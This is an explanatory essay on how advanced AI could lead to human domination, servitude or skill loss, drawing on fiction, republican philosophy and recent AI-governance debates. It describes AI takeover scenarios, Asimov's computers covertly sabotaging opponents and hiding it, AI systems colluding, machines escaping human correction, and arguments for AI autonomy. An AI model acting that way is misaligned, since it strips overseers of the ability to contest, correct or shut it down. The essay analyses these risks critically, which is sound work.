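# Domination, servitude and regression: how relations between humans and advanced AI could go wrong

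## The three outcomes and the history of the idea

Domination, servitude and regression are three lasting conditions that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about for humans without killing anyone. Under domination, machines or the few people who control them would hold unchecked power over everyone else. Under servitude, people would spend their lives working for ends that are not theirs. Under regression, people would lose abilities that they or their grandparents once had. These conditions can occur separately, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Writers have worried about them since the 1860s but have mostly treated them as a single fate.

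Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the other ever uses it, when the other does not have to answer to one's interests or views. The idea comes from political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists broadly agree that domination is an unconstrained and unjust kind of social power, and that it comes in degrees. Slavery is the standard example (the Latin *dominus* means "master"). Neorepublicans, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, hold that even a slaveholder who leaves the slaves alone dominates them, because they can live as they like only while the slaveholder lets them.

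Servitude is a condition in which people work or obey for ends that they did not choose and cannot refuse. Most employees had no say in what their firm makes, but they are not in servitude, because they can quit. Wages and good treatment do not rule out servitude.

Regression is the loss of abilities by individuals, generations or whole societies. A pilot who stops flying by hand and gets worse at it has regressed as an individual. Children who never learn long division haven't lost an ability they once had, but their generation has regressed if their grandparents could all do it.

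### Each outcome without the other two

People can live under domination even if the AI system that dominates them never interferes. On a hypothetical island, electricity, payments and police all run through one AI system. It could prevent any islander from doing almost anything, and no court, vote or switch could stop it, but in forty years it has never interfered. The islanders are not in servitude, since they farm, trade and sail for their own purposes. Nor have they regressed, since nobody has lost a skill and their schools turn out good mathematicians.

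An example of servitude without domination or regression is harder to construct. Suppose an AI manager assigns tasks at a battery plant, the only source of paid work for hundreds of kilometres, and the workers cannot afford to move away. Parliament, which the workers help elect, sets by law what the plant makes and which orders the manager may give, and a tribunal cancels any order that breaks the rules. The workers argued for a different product and lost the vote. The pay is good and the work keeps their skills sharp. The workers are not dominated, because whoever gives orders has to answer for them, but they spend their days working toward a goal they did not choose and cannot refuse. Conscripts in a well-run democracy are in a similar position.

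Some philosophers would reject that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether only agents can dominate or social structures can too. The "labor republicans", critics of industrial capitalism, argued that people who must accept a boss in order to live are unfree even before they have a particular one. By that standard, the structure of the local economy dominates the battery workers. Pettit and others reply that structures make domination possible but don't dominate anyone, since to be dominated is to have a master. The definition used here follows the narrower view. One advantage is that it separates two complaints with different remedies. A second employer, or an income that people could live on without working, would end the servitude at the plant but would not restrain the system on the island.

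Workplaces can combine servitude with unaccountable power. The encyclopedia cites warehouse and delivery workers under algorithms that set workloads, cut the paid hours of people who fall short and can dismiss them, typically with no way to contest the result. If those workers cannot afford to quit, they are also in servitude. It is a further question whether their master is the algorithm or the firm that installed it.

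Regression could happen without domination or servitude in a country where people relied on pocket devices for all their arithmetic and route-finding. Dozens of firms would make the devices, the designs would be public, and no firm or government could switch them off or use them to steer anyone. People would go where they liked and work at what they liked, but few could cross their own city or check the change from a purchase without a device. How bad their condition was would depend on what they had gained in exchange (perhaps they would be better musicians than their ancestors) and on whether the devices kept working. They would also be slow to notice if one firm bought up the rest and began sending them by routes that suited it. Their loss of skill, which had looked harmless, would then have helped that firm to dominate them.

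### Power, delegation, dependence and lock-in

The terms "power-over" and "power-to" help describe how ordinary use of AI might lead to any of these conditions. Power-over is the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not. Power-to is the ability to get things done. The same change can increase a person's power-to and put them under someone else's power-over. For example, a shopkeeper who hands accounts, ordering and pricing over to an AI system gets more done. But the company that runs the system gains power over the shopkeeper if it can change the terms or withdraw the service at will, and sales figures will reflect only the gain in productivity.

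Delegation is handing a task or decision to an AI system. It may do no harm as long as the person who delegates can take the task back. Dependence begins when people can no longer do without the system, or could do so only with hardship they will not accept. Deskilling, the decline of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task, can lead to dependence. So can competition, since a shopkeeper who still remembers how to keep books by hand may go bankrupt doing so against rivals who use AI.

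Lock-in goes further than dependence, because a locked-in arrangement is so stable that there is no realistic way to undo it. A town with a single water main depends on it, since nobody can go without water for a week, but the town is not locked in if it can build a second main over ten years. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns whether people would be dependent or locked in, and for how long.

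*Superintelligence* usually means an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, though writers differ on whose goals count. Alignment alone would not prevent the three outcomes, because an owner could use a system that serves them faithfully to dominate everyone else. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any seizure of power. The philosopher Adam Bales uses *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, and *incapacitation* for losing the power to build a good life, as distinct from losing skills.

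### Where the fears came from

These worries are older than the computer. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) traced the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve back to the 1860s, just after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Most of their sources are fiction, which can show that an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely. They also acknowledge that their selection may lean towards gloomy works.

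Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand, read Darwin and in June 1863 sent a Christchurch newspaper a mock-solemn letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, so humans were building their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Their kindness would therefore depend on that need, but Butler granted that machines might one day reproduce without help, and did not say how they would treat people then. The same dependence is central to today's argument that institutions look after people because they need them, and may stop once AI does the work. The comparison with livestock supports Butler's expectation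 less well than he suggested, because someone who needs an animal's services has a reason to keep it working but not always a reason to keep it happy.

Butler ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is an early argument from lock-in, but its conclusion does not follow, because people who cannot give up their machines depend on them but do not necessarily work for the machines' ends. Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), Butler instead described tools as extra limbs that enlarge what a person can do. On this view, machines add to human power-to, and there is no rival party to hold power over anyone.

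Butler returned to the fear in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and later recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of it he wrote. In the novel's imaginary treatise, "The Book of the Machines", machines live off human effort like parasites, as Taylor and Dorin recount. People put labour and thought into making machines breed better because each improvement is profitable, and no machine has to intend anything. Human bodies also degenerate in the treatise, because natural selection no longer keeps them fit once machines make the weak as capable as the strong. In present-day arguments about regression, the cause is instead lack of practice, which can have its effect within a single career. The novel's account of dependence is closer to the current debate and outlines what is now called gradual disempowerment. The population had grown because of its machines, so people had to choose between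 "much present suffering" and being "gradually superseded by our own creatures", and many seemed ready to accept the second.

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes life under such dependence. People sit alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. A passenger who drops a book on the way to an airship feels his arm muscles and leaves the book where it fell. Kuno, a rebel, regains his strength and sense of distance by pacing railway platforms and exercising. One person can therefore reverse the physical decline, but not the loss of technical knowledge, because each of the Machine's attendants has mastered only part of the instructions and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Complaints go to a committee that promises to forward them to a Central Committee, which accepts no personal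 complaints, and people get used to the faults. The authorities abolish respirators, which removes the last easy way to visit the surface. Then the apparatus that mends the Machine breaks down, nobody can repair it, and the civilisation dies.

Nobody has seized power in Forster's "The Machine Stops". The Central Committee announces changes that it did not cause, and Forster attributes them to a pressure with no particular source. People lose skills, power becomes unaccountable, and ways of leaving the system disappear, in roughly the order that writers on gradual disempowerment now fear. The final catastrophe depends on a more specific condition, a single interconnected Machine with no backup. A society that relied on many separate systems might lose just as many abilities without ever collapsing.

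In John W. Campbell's "The Machine", published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, the Machine works perfectly and leaves on purpose. According to mporcius (2021), a blogger who read the story in the original magazine, aliens built the Machine to improve their lives, but their descendants sank into ignorance and worshipped it, so it abandoned them for their own good. It came to Earth in the 1950s, produced the same result, and departs again in the early twenty-second century. Most people cannot cope with the cold and hunger that follow, but a self-educated minority, including a man who has built an aeroplane as a hobby, founds a community that can feed and defend itself. The story thus contains the argument that even a benevolent and competent machine can cause regression. It also suggests that skills a few people keep up for pleasure can help them survive if the machine goes away. Some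 generations later, however, the survivors' descendants move south, where food hangs on the trees, and lose the drive to work and think even without a Machine. Campbell evidently blamed ease in general, which is a much broader and more doubtful claim than that tools weaken the skills they replace.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is more about rule than decay. In 2052, four computers manage the world's regional economies, and they have begun to make small errors that happen to hurt members of a movement opposed to them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The computers must not let humanity come to harm and have concluded that humanity needs them, so they quietly weaken their opponents and hide this to avoid resistance. This is benevolent domination, and people brought it about by delegating control. The story also anticipates a central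 worry in alignment research, that a system may protect its own position as a means to the goal its makers gave it. Calvin defends the outcome by arguing that humanity never controlled its future anyway, since natural and economic forces always set the terms. She overlooks a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws between misfortune and domination. People are vulnerable to bad weather without being dominated by it, whereas Asimov's computers single people out for their politics.

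In the same year the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), published *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener favoured automation and hoped it would free people from drudgery, but he saw an immediate economic danger, because almost all workers might soon lose the only thing they had to sell, their labour. He also warned that machines able to learn could slip out of human control if supervision lapsed, leaving people dependent on them or even under their direction, and that entrusting decisions to devices unlikely to share human values was risky. The book thus combines arguments about lost jobs and misaligned goals, which later writers often pursue separately. Butler had written in 1863 that the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time", whereas Wiener thought it depended on whether people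 kept supervising them and on whose benefit they were put to work for.

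## Would a benevolent machine ruler still dominate us?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argued in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that humanity could not be free under any superintelligence, however friendly. The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical island where one AI system runs the electricity, the payments and the police, even though the system has left everyone alone for forty years and many people would call the islanders free, at least while it stays kind. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and most disputes about his argument concern details of that account.

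### Pettit's account of domination

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which Sparrow quotes, defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) explains that someone interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.

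Power is "arbitrary", in the technical sense used here, when its holder can use it or not as they please, without having to answer to the people subject to it. It need not be random or cruel, and an arbitrary ruler may be wise and never make a bad decision. Contestation stops power from being arbitrary, because it lets people challenge a decision with some prospect of changing it. Republicans can therefore accept a good deal of law. A tax office, for example, takes money from people who would rather keep it, but they can appeal, sue, complain in the newspapers and vote the government out.

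Pettit regards domination as clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. A basic liberty must be one that everybody can exercise at the same time, which rules out a liberty to imprison others. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough: people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, not whether they feel it, since a timid person may fear someone harmless and a brave slave may not fear the master. Trivial powers don't matter, and social norms or the threat of disgrace can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without any law.

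### Sparrow's argument about pets

Sparrow starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made to *Life* magazine in 1970. Minsky said that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only if the computers let them. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many later writers have in effect tried to avoid relying on luck by asking how to build a "friendly AI" that would go on caring about human welfare. Sparrow objects to being a pet at all, because a dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

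Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), a reply to Sparrow, sets out the argument as a series of premises. With Pettit's definition included, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If so, they ought not to want any agent to dominate them.
3. An agent dominates us if it can interfere in our choices without having to answer to our interests or views.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices in that way.
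5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt it. He takes no position on how likely that is. But he grants that in some circumstances people perhaps ought to agree to become an AI's pets.

Premise 4 has attracted the most resistance. One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used in our interests leaves us free only if we could resist it. The friendly AI might instead consult people and carry out their decisions, as civil servants do for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that freedom requires, as well as a government that listens, that citizens it fails to convince can stop it, in the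 last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on friendly AI generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why they worry about its motives. On that assumption, it would consult people only as long as it wished to.

Sparrow takes this assumption from the people he is arguing against, and his conclusion applies only where the assumption holds. If people could overrule or switch off a system, premise 4 would be false of that system, however clever it was.

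A bolder reply is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that the machine could still harm us if it wanted to. He holds that freedom requires it to be unable to harm us, presumably because its design rules out wanting to. He doubts that an entity with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that a machine with fixed motives would serve a fixed idea of human interests, which might come to differ from people's own idea of them.

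The first two of these answers are weak. If a design makes a wish impossible, it matters little what the machine would do if it had that wish. Luck points out that most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. Sparrow's worry about fixed motives is much stronger. If the machine could only ever want to serve human interests as its designers understood them, it would overrule people as soon as they changed their minds about what was good for them, and they would have no way to contest it. Its power would then be arbitrary in Pettit's sense, even though it could never wish anyone harm. A correctable machine would avoid this problem, but only if people could correct it whether or not it agreed.

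Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. People who depended on a superintelligence's goodwill would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and they would find it hard to make plans because they would have to guess how it might react. He says many women and many employees already know what this kind of relationship is like. The islanders might feel none of this if, after forty quiet years, they had forgotten who controlled the electricity. By Pettit's standard they would still fail the test, because they would have good reason to be afraid.

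### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. Luck borrows a minimal conception from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, on which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, since it would always know the best action and nothing irrational would divert it from doing it. It need never intervene in the world, but it must be able to.

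Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness would not make God answerable to us, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI, including believers, should therefore wish that God did not exist. Luck expects people who would like there to be a God to find this too much to accept, and suggests that they reject premise 1. Luck thinks we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons.

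In support, Luck describes two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, sinks into decadence despite the machine's efforts, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. In one, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the machine dominates us in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a ruler can still intervene when it is right to do so. Luck's everyday example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that children need their parents to hold some unchecked power over them, because removing that power would also destroy the intimacy and care that children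 need. Luck grants that adults are not children and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

The comparison with God succeeds against the argument as Sparrow states it, at least for readers who would welcome a God. Other readers can accept the conclusion. The comparison is less useful to someone deciding whether to build the machine. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas a company would have to make its AI good, and the rest of humanity would have to trust the company's claim that it had succeeded. Nobody chooses whether God exists, either. It is consistent to welcome a perfectly good ruler who has always been there but refuse to install one whose goodness nobody can check.

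The story of the aliens is a good reason to want a guard with one narrow task, but it doesn't by itself justify a general ruler. Nobody has a basic liberty to exterminate others, since a basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise together. A machine that could only block such attacks would therefore protect the aliens from domination by us without restricting our basic liberties. But Luck's machine can interfere in anything, and it alone decides when to do so. A general ruler may still be hard to avoid if any machine strong enough to stop a united humanity could also do anything else it chose. In that case, Luck and Sparrow disagree only about whether the guard is worth the domination that comes with it, and Sparrow's own exception shows that he thinks it could be.

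### Whether the mere possibility of interference is enough

In 2023 Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master, pressed the objection that if people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them, then perhaps everyone is always unfree, because any group of strangers could band together against anyone. Pettit replies by distinguishing power that someone already has from power that someone might acquire. An employer who can dismiss a worker for speaking out about politics has that power now, even if the employer would never use it. A stranger who might buy the firm next year and acquire the power does not yet dominate anyone. In both cases the worker has reason to worry in proportion to how likely the interference is. But only in the first case can the worker also complain of living under somebody's power, and this complaint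 remains however unlikely the interference becomes.

Pettit adds that dominators must know that they could interfere, because people who do not know this are not able to interfere. Strangers who could gang up on someone do not dominate that person if none of them realises they could. In Pettit's contrasting example, the customers of a café are hostile racists, and each knows that the others would back anyone who told a newcomer to get out. They dominate the newcomer as a group even before anyone speaks.

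For AI, this means that nobody is now dominated by a superintelligence, since none exists yet. People can only weigh the chance that one will come to dominate them, so Sparrow's conclusion is about what to build. Once a machine could override every human control, though, people would not be free even if it were unlikely to use that power. An AI company that showed its system was very unlikely to turn on people would have answered the worry about likelihood, but not the complaint about power. (Whether machines would want to use such power is a separate question.) As in the café example, several AI systems, none able to defy humans alone, could dominate humans together if each knew that the others would support it.

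An AI system might have the means to override its operators without having worked this out. Under Pettit's condition about knowledge, it would not dominate them until it noticed. But their defences would be just as weak before then, so they would be unwise to take comfort from the delay.

A machine ruler would be less objectionable on Kolodny's view. Kolodny thinks the central wrong is subordination, in which one person ranks beneath another, and that only individual human beings can stand in that relation. Pettit illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. A husband of complete goodwill, who perhaps even regrets the power the law gives him, is enough to solve Nora's problem if it is subordination, but if it is domination, the law must change. A machine is not a human being and so could not subordinate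 anyone in Kolodny's sense, although Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too. Readers who dislike the idea of being a pet because it is humiliating may therefore find Sparrow's argument less persuasive than readers who dislike being at someone's mercy.

### Whether the master is the machine or its owner

Domination requires an agent, and an AI system is not obviously one. Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies this to groups as well as individuals, including a team of lifeguards with ready plans for only a few kinds of emergency. His definition does not require a human body, and an AI system that pursues a long task through changing conditions would seem to meet it.

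Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in "Rule by Automation" (2022), which Hamilton discusses at length in *Digital Domination* (2025), that algorithms cannot dominate anybody because they have no will. They think government by algorithm might even reduce domination, because it would leave officials less discretion and would not depend on anyone's mood, hunger or pride. They add the condition that citizens must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, and that the algorithm must not merely transmit its makers' will.

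Hamilton argues that today's advertising and social media algorithms do not meet this condition, and that the companies behind them already dominate their users. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on a shared device will not spoil the surprise. Like a slave who flatters the master, he changes his behaviour before anyone has interfered. In another, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by cutting off his access. Hamilton also cites an experiment in which researchers made people's Facebook feeds more positive or more negative, and those people then posted in the same mood. Users have little "antipower", Pettit's word for the ability to hold the powerful to account. Deleting an account gives them little more, since data is collected nearly everywhere and other people's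 feeds still affect how they vote.

These cases differ in strength. The ring buyer is dominated only in a very weak sense, if at all, because nobody at an advertising company intends to reveal a marriage proposal and the stakes are small. The chatbot candidate fits the definition much better. Even if the decision was sensible, a company knowingly removed an option from a local election, and the town's voters had no say in it. The claim about opinions is somewhere in between. Hamilton acknowledges research suggesting that the algorithms radicalise people less than many had feared, and replies that unused power is still power. A republican has to accept that reply, but it depends on executives being able to change users' beliefs at will, and an experiment on the mood of people's posts does not show that they can.

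Where AI is in use today, then, the people who deploy it are the most likely masters. They know what they can do with it, and nobody doubts that they have wills. Courts, regulators and competitors can put pressure on a company. Hamilton recommends more of this pressure, including from international institutions, because a single country has trouble holding a multinational firm to account. These remedies would not restrain a machine that its makers could not control.

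### Rost's test of a superintelligent authority

Constitutions restrain human rulers who know more than the people they govern, so perhaps one could also restrain a superintelligence. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) tests this idea on a deliberately favourable case. Rost imagines a single superintelligent system with one limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, they can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. The system sincerely tries to do its job. Rost asks six questions about this arrangement, after first trying each on a human institution.

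| Condition | Question | Human comparison | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A US court's use of a sentencing algorithm | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalise it? | Central banks | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
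| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it keep to tasks that lower levels cannot do? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

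The comparison with central banks shows why the size of the gap matters. A central banker knows more about money than most legislators, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the banker with help from their own economists, and appoint somebody else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. A limited mandate would also be hard to maintain, because legislatures would hand over more tasks after the system did the first ones so well, and in a crisis people would forgive it for exceeding its powers if it succeeded.

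Four of the six conditions fail in ways Rost calls structural, meaning the failures would persist however engineers built the system. For two of these conditions, subsidiarity and resilience, Rost suggests improvements such as firmer legal boundaries or several systems that check one another. Rost knows of no institutional remedy for the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. Reformers can narrow a human institution's mandate or replace its officials when it dominates people, but such changes would not remove power that comes from the difference in ability between an AI and the people it rules.

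Rost's test takes its conditions from democratic and republican theory, so any ruler far cleverer than its subjects may seem bound to fail it. Rost raises this objection and replies that human institutions get mixed results under the same conditions, which would not happen if the test were rigged. This reply shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a non-human ruler that fails it has done anything wrong. Rost partly concedes this by saying that some failures may expose a limit of the theory. The test is also demanding because failing any one of its six conditions means failing overall, and Rost admits that no existing institution of this kind satisfies all of them perfectly.

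The verdict on legitimacy is less secure than the verdict on non-domination. It depends on the assumption that humans could not follow the machine's reasoning even with full access to it, and Rost accepts that the result would change if they only lacked the tools to read it. People can also check some conclusions that they could never have found. A chess program picks its moves by a search that no human could carry out, but a strong player can often see afterwards why a move wins. A superintelligence might justify many of its decisions in the same way. The verdict on non-domination would still hold, because people could understand a decision without being able to reverse it. Several systems checking one another might help with that, provided they did not come to an arrangement like the one among the customers in Pettit's café.

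### The case for accepting AI rule or AI autonomy

Rost thinks the best case for rule by AI is that political institutions earn their legitimacy by producing just outcomes, and a superintelligence might produce better ones than humans do. The relevant comparison is with existing governments. Someone living under a corrupt tyrant already lacks freedom in Pettit's sense, so they would lose no freedom and gain a great deal if a kind machine replaced the tyrant. At the end of a long list of safeguards in *Republicanism*, Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Luck uses this passage against Sparrow.

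Rost answers that people would need some independent way to tell whether the outcomes were good. They might go by the machine's record, as patients do with a surgeon whose methods they don't understand. But a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. This argument is persuasive for subtle goods such as a culture's vitality, but less so for basic ones, because people know without an expert's help when they are hungry or in prison. A victim of tyranny could reasonably accept the exchange, although human tyrants eventually die and a machine ruler might not. People in a working democracy would be giving up much more.

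A different argument starts from the machines' interests. If an AI system has a mind rich enough to hold preferences that matter, what it is made of seems a poor reason to deny it freedom. Parents let their children grow up, make their own choices and sometimes become powerful. Most people would be horrified if engineers designed human beings to serve their parents, protected them from abuse but gave them no other rights, and rewrote their wishes whenever they formed any of their own. Yet alignment research, as many practise it, aims at something similar for AI. Some defenders of AI autonomy conclude that humans should accept a peaceful decline in their share of power, provided they keep their rights and property. Europe's landowning aristocrats lost their dominance during industrialisation, but many still grew richer. These defenders also argue that an AI system with lawful ways to pursue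 its goals would have less reason to rebel.

Nobody has established that AI systems have such interests, but if they do, republicans ought to take this seriously, because an owner who can rewrite a mind at will holds arbitrary power over it. Sparrow himself sees a deep tension between an AI's freedom and ours. But the comparison with children supports equal citizenship for machines, and equal citizens answer to the same laws. A grown child whom no court or army could restrain would also endanger freedom. The example of the aristocrats is limited too. They lost influence to people of roughly equal ability, and the law went on protecting their estates. It is doubtful that laws would similarly protect humans once institutions no longer needed them.

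### Would a cap on superintelligence help?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman came close to Sparrow's diagnosis. In their post *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They propose that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that nobody pass each successive threshold without first showing that safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew. In a short commentary also titled *People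 must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Limiting a model's ability requires a way to measure it. Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), had proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. During its first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next, the model's "loss" is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

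Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he pointed out that loss takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, so a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. He called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that any complete scheme for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (52%, with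 a margin from 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A perplexity score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, unless someone can say what level of text prediction corresponds to being too clever for humans to overrule.

If someone found a better measure, a cap would go further towards meeting Sparrow's objection than friendliness does, because it limits what the machine can do to people, whatever its goals. If no AI system ever became too capable for people to contest and stop, premise 4 would be false. But ability is only one source of power. The system on the island need not be cleverer than the islanders to control them, because it runs everything they rely on and has no off switch. A cap would therefore have to come with limits on what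 AI systems are allowed to run.

Much also depends on why the limits rise. If they rise because people have become more capable, the gap stays the same. If they rise because companies have more confidence in their safety measures, the gap widens. People would still keep their freedom if those measures were controls they could use against an unwilling machine, but not if companies were merely confident that the machine had good goals, because people would then be relying on its goodwill, as Minsky's pets would.

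Who enforces the cap also matters. Pettit distinguishes constraints that citizens impose on officials from ideals that officials ought to live up to, and republican freedom requires the constraints. A limit that AI companies adopt among themselves, and can raise or abandon when they choose, is closer to an ideal. It might keep the machines from dominating anyone but still leave the public dependent on the companies' restraint. A legal cap, with inspectors whom the companies could not overrule and the public could hold to account, would come closer to what Pettit asks for.

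## Why powerful machines might, or might not, put humans to work

A machine that people could not overrule would dominate them even if it never gave an order, but it would put them into servitude only if it had a use for their work. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, sets out what would have to be true for that to happen. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek a great deal of power, get it, and care nothing for human flourishing, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He then asks whether humans would lose power as a result, a question he thinks other writers have neglected.

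### From AI's gain to human loss

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination, in his usage, is illegitimate power over people. He thinks a strong enough AI would plainly have such power, so he concentrates on whether it would use it. Incapacitation would undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and find meaning. Disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over where civilisation goes, can happen without the other two. Humans might keep the Earth and run it well while AI systems settled the rest of the Milky Way. People would then live good lives but have no say in most of what civilisation became. Bales does not list servitude separately, but it belongs under domination, as the case in which an AI uses its power over people to direct their work.

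Bales shows that AI could gain power without humans losing it. The argument that one party's gain in power is always another's loss confuses power-over, which requires someone to be dominated, with power-to, the ability to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer can do more as a result, and so can the patients. People usually expect AI to seek power because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence. This is a reason to seek power-to, but it does not yet establish anything about power over people.

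Repairing the argument requires explaining why a system that wanted to get things done would also want to control humans. Bales gives two reasons: human labour, physical or intellectual, is useful, and people who are free to act might switch the system off or build a competitor. Conflict can also arise without a failure of alignment. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that if two hostile groups of humans each built an AI that served them faithfully, the two systems would be in conflict too.

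An AI that wanted people's labour would want them healthy, skilled and busy, while one that only feared them would want them harmless. Bales notes that making them harmless might only require keeping them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. For example, a ban on building rival AI systems would restrict people without making them work. Servitude therefore depends almost entirely on the AI's need for labour.

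### The Goldilocks zone

Suppose an AI system wants to build radio telescopes. If it is not very capable, it can design them and order parts, but its owners can shut it down in an afternoon. It needs thousands of electricians and cannot force them to work, so it has to pay them. If the public would rather have a hospital on the site, the hospital gets built.

At a middle level, the system runs the region's electricity grid, banks and armed drones, and people could stop it only by a well-organised revolt. But it has no robot that can splice a high-voltage cable in the rain, so it cannot build a telescope without electricians. It now has both the power and a motive to force them to work. It also has a motive to watch them closely, because they could cut the cables.

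The system's robots dig the copper, splice the cables and build more robots, and it keeps so many backups that no revolt could succeed. Forcing the electricians to work would be easier than ever, but they would only slow the system down.

Bales calls the middle range the "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need or fear them. The zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to do without them. In the example, the zone exists only because the system has uneven abilities and can run a bank but not repair a cable. Such unevenness, which Bales mentions in a note, is probably the best reason to take the zone seriously, since AI has so far advanced faster at computer work than at manual work.

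People would not necessarily be safe once the system had left the zone. A system that wanted many telescopes might clear farms to make room for them. Bales treats this as a separate route to incapacitation, because an AI can take the resources people need to survive without giving them orders, whether or not it needs or fears them.

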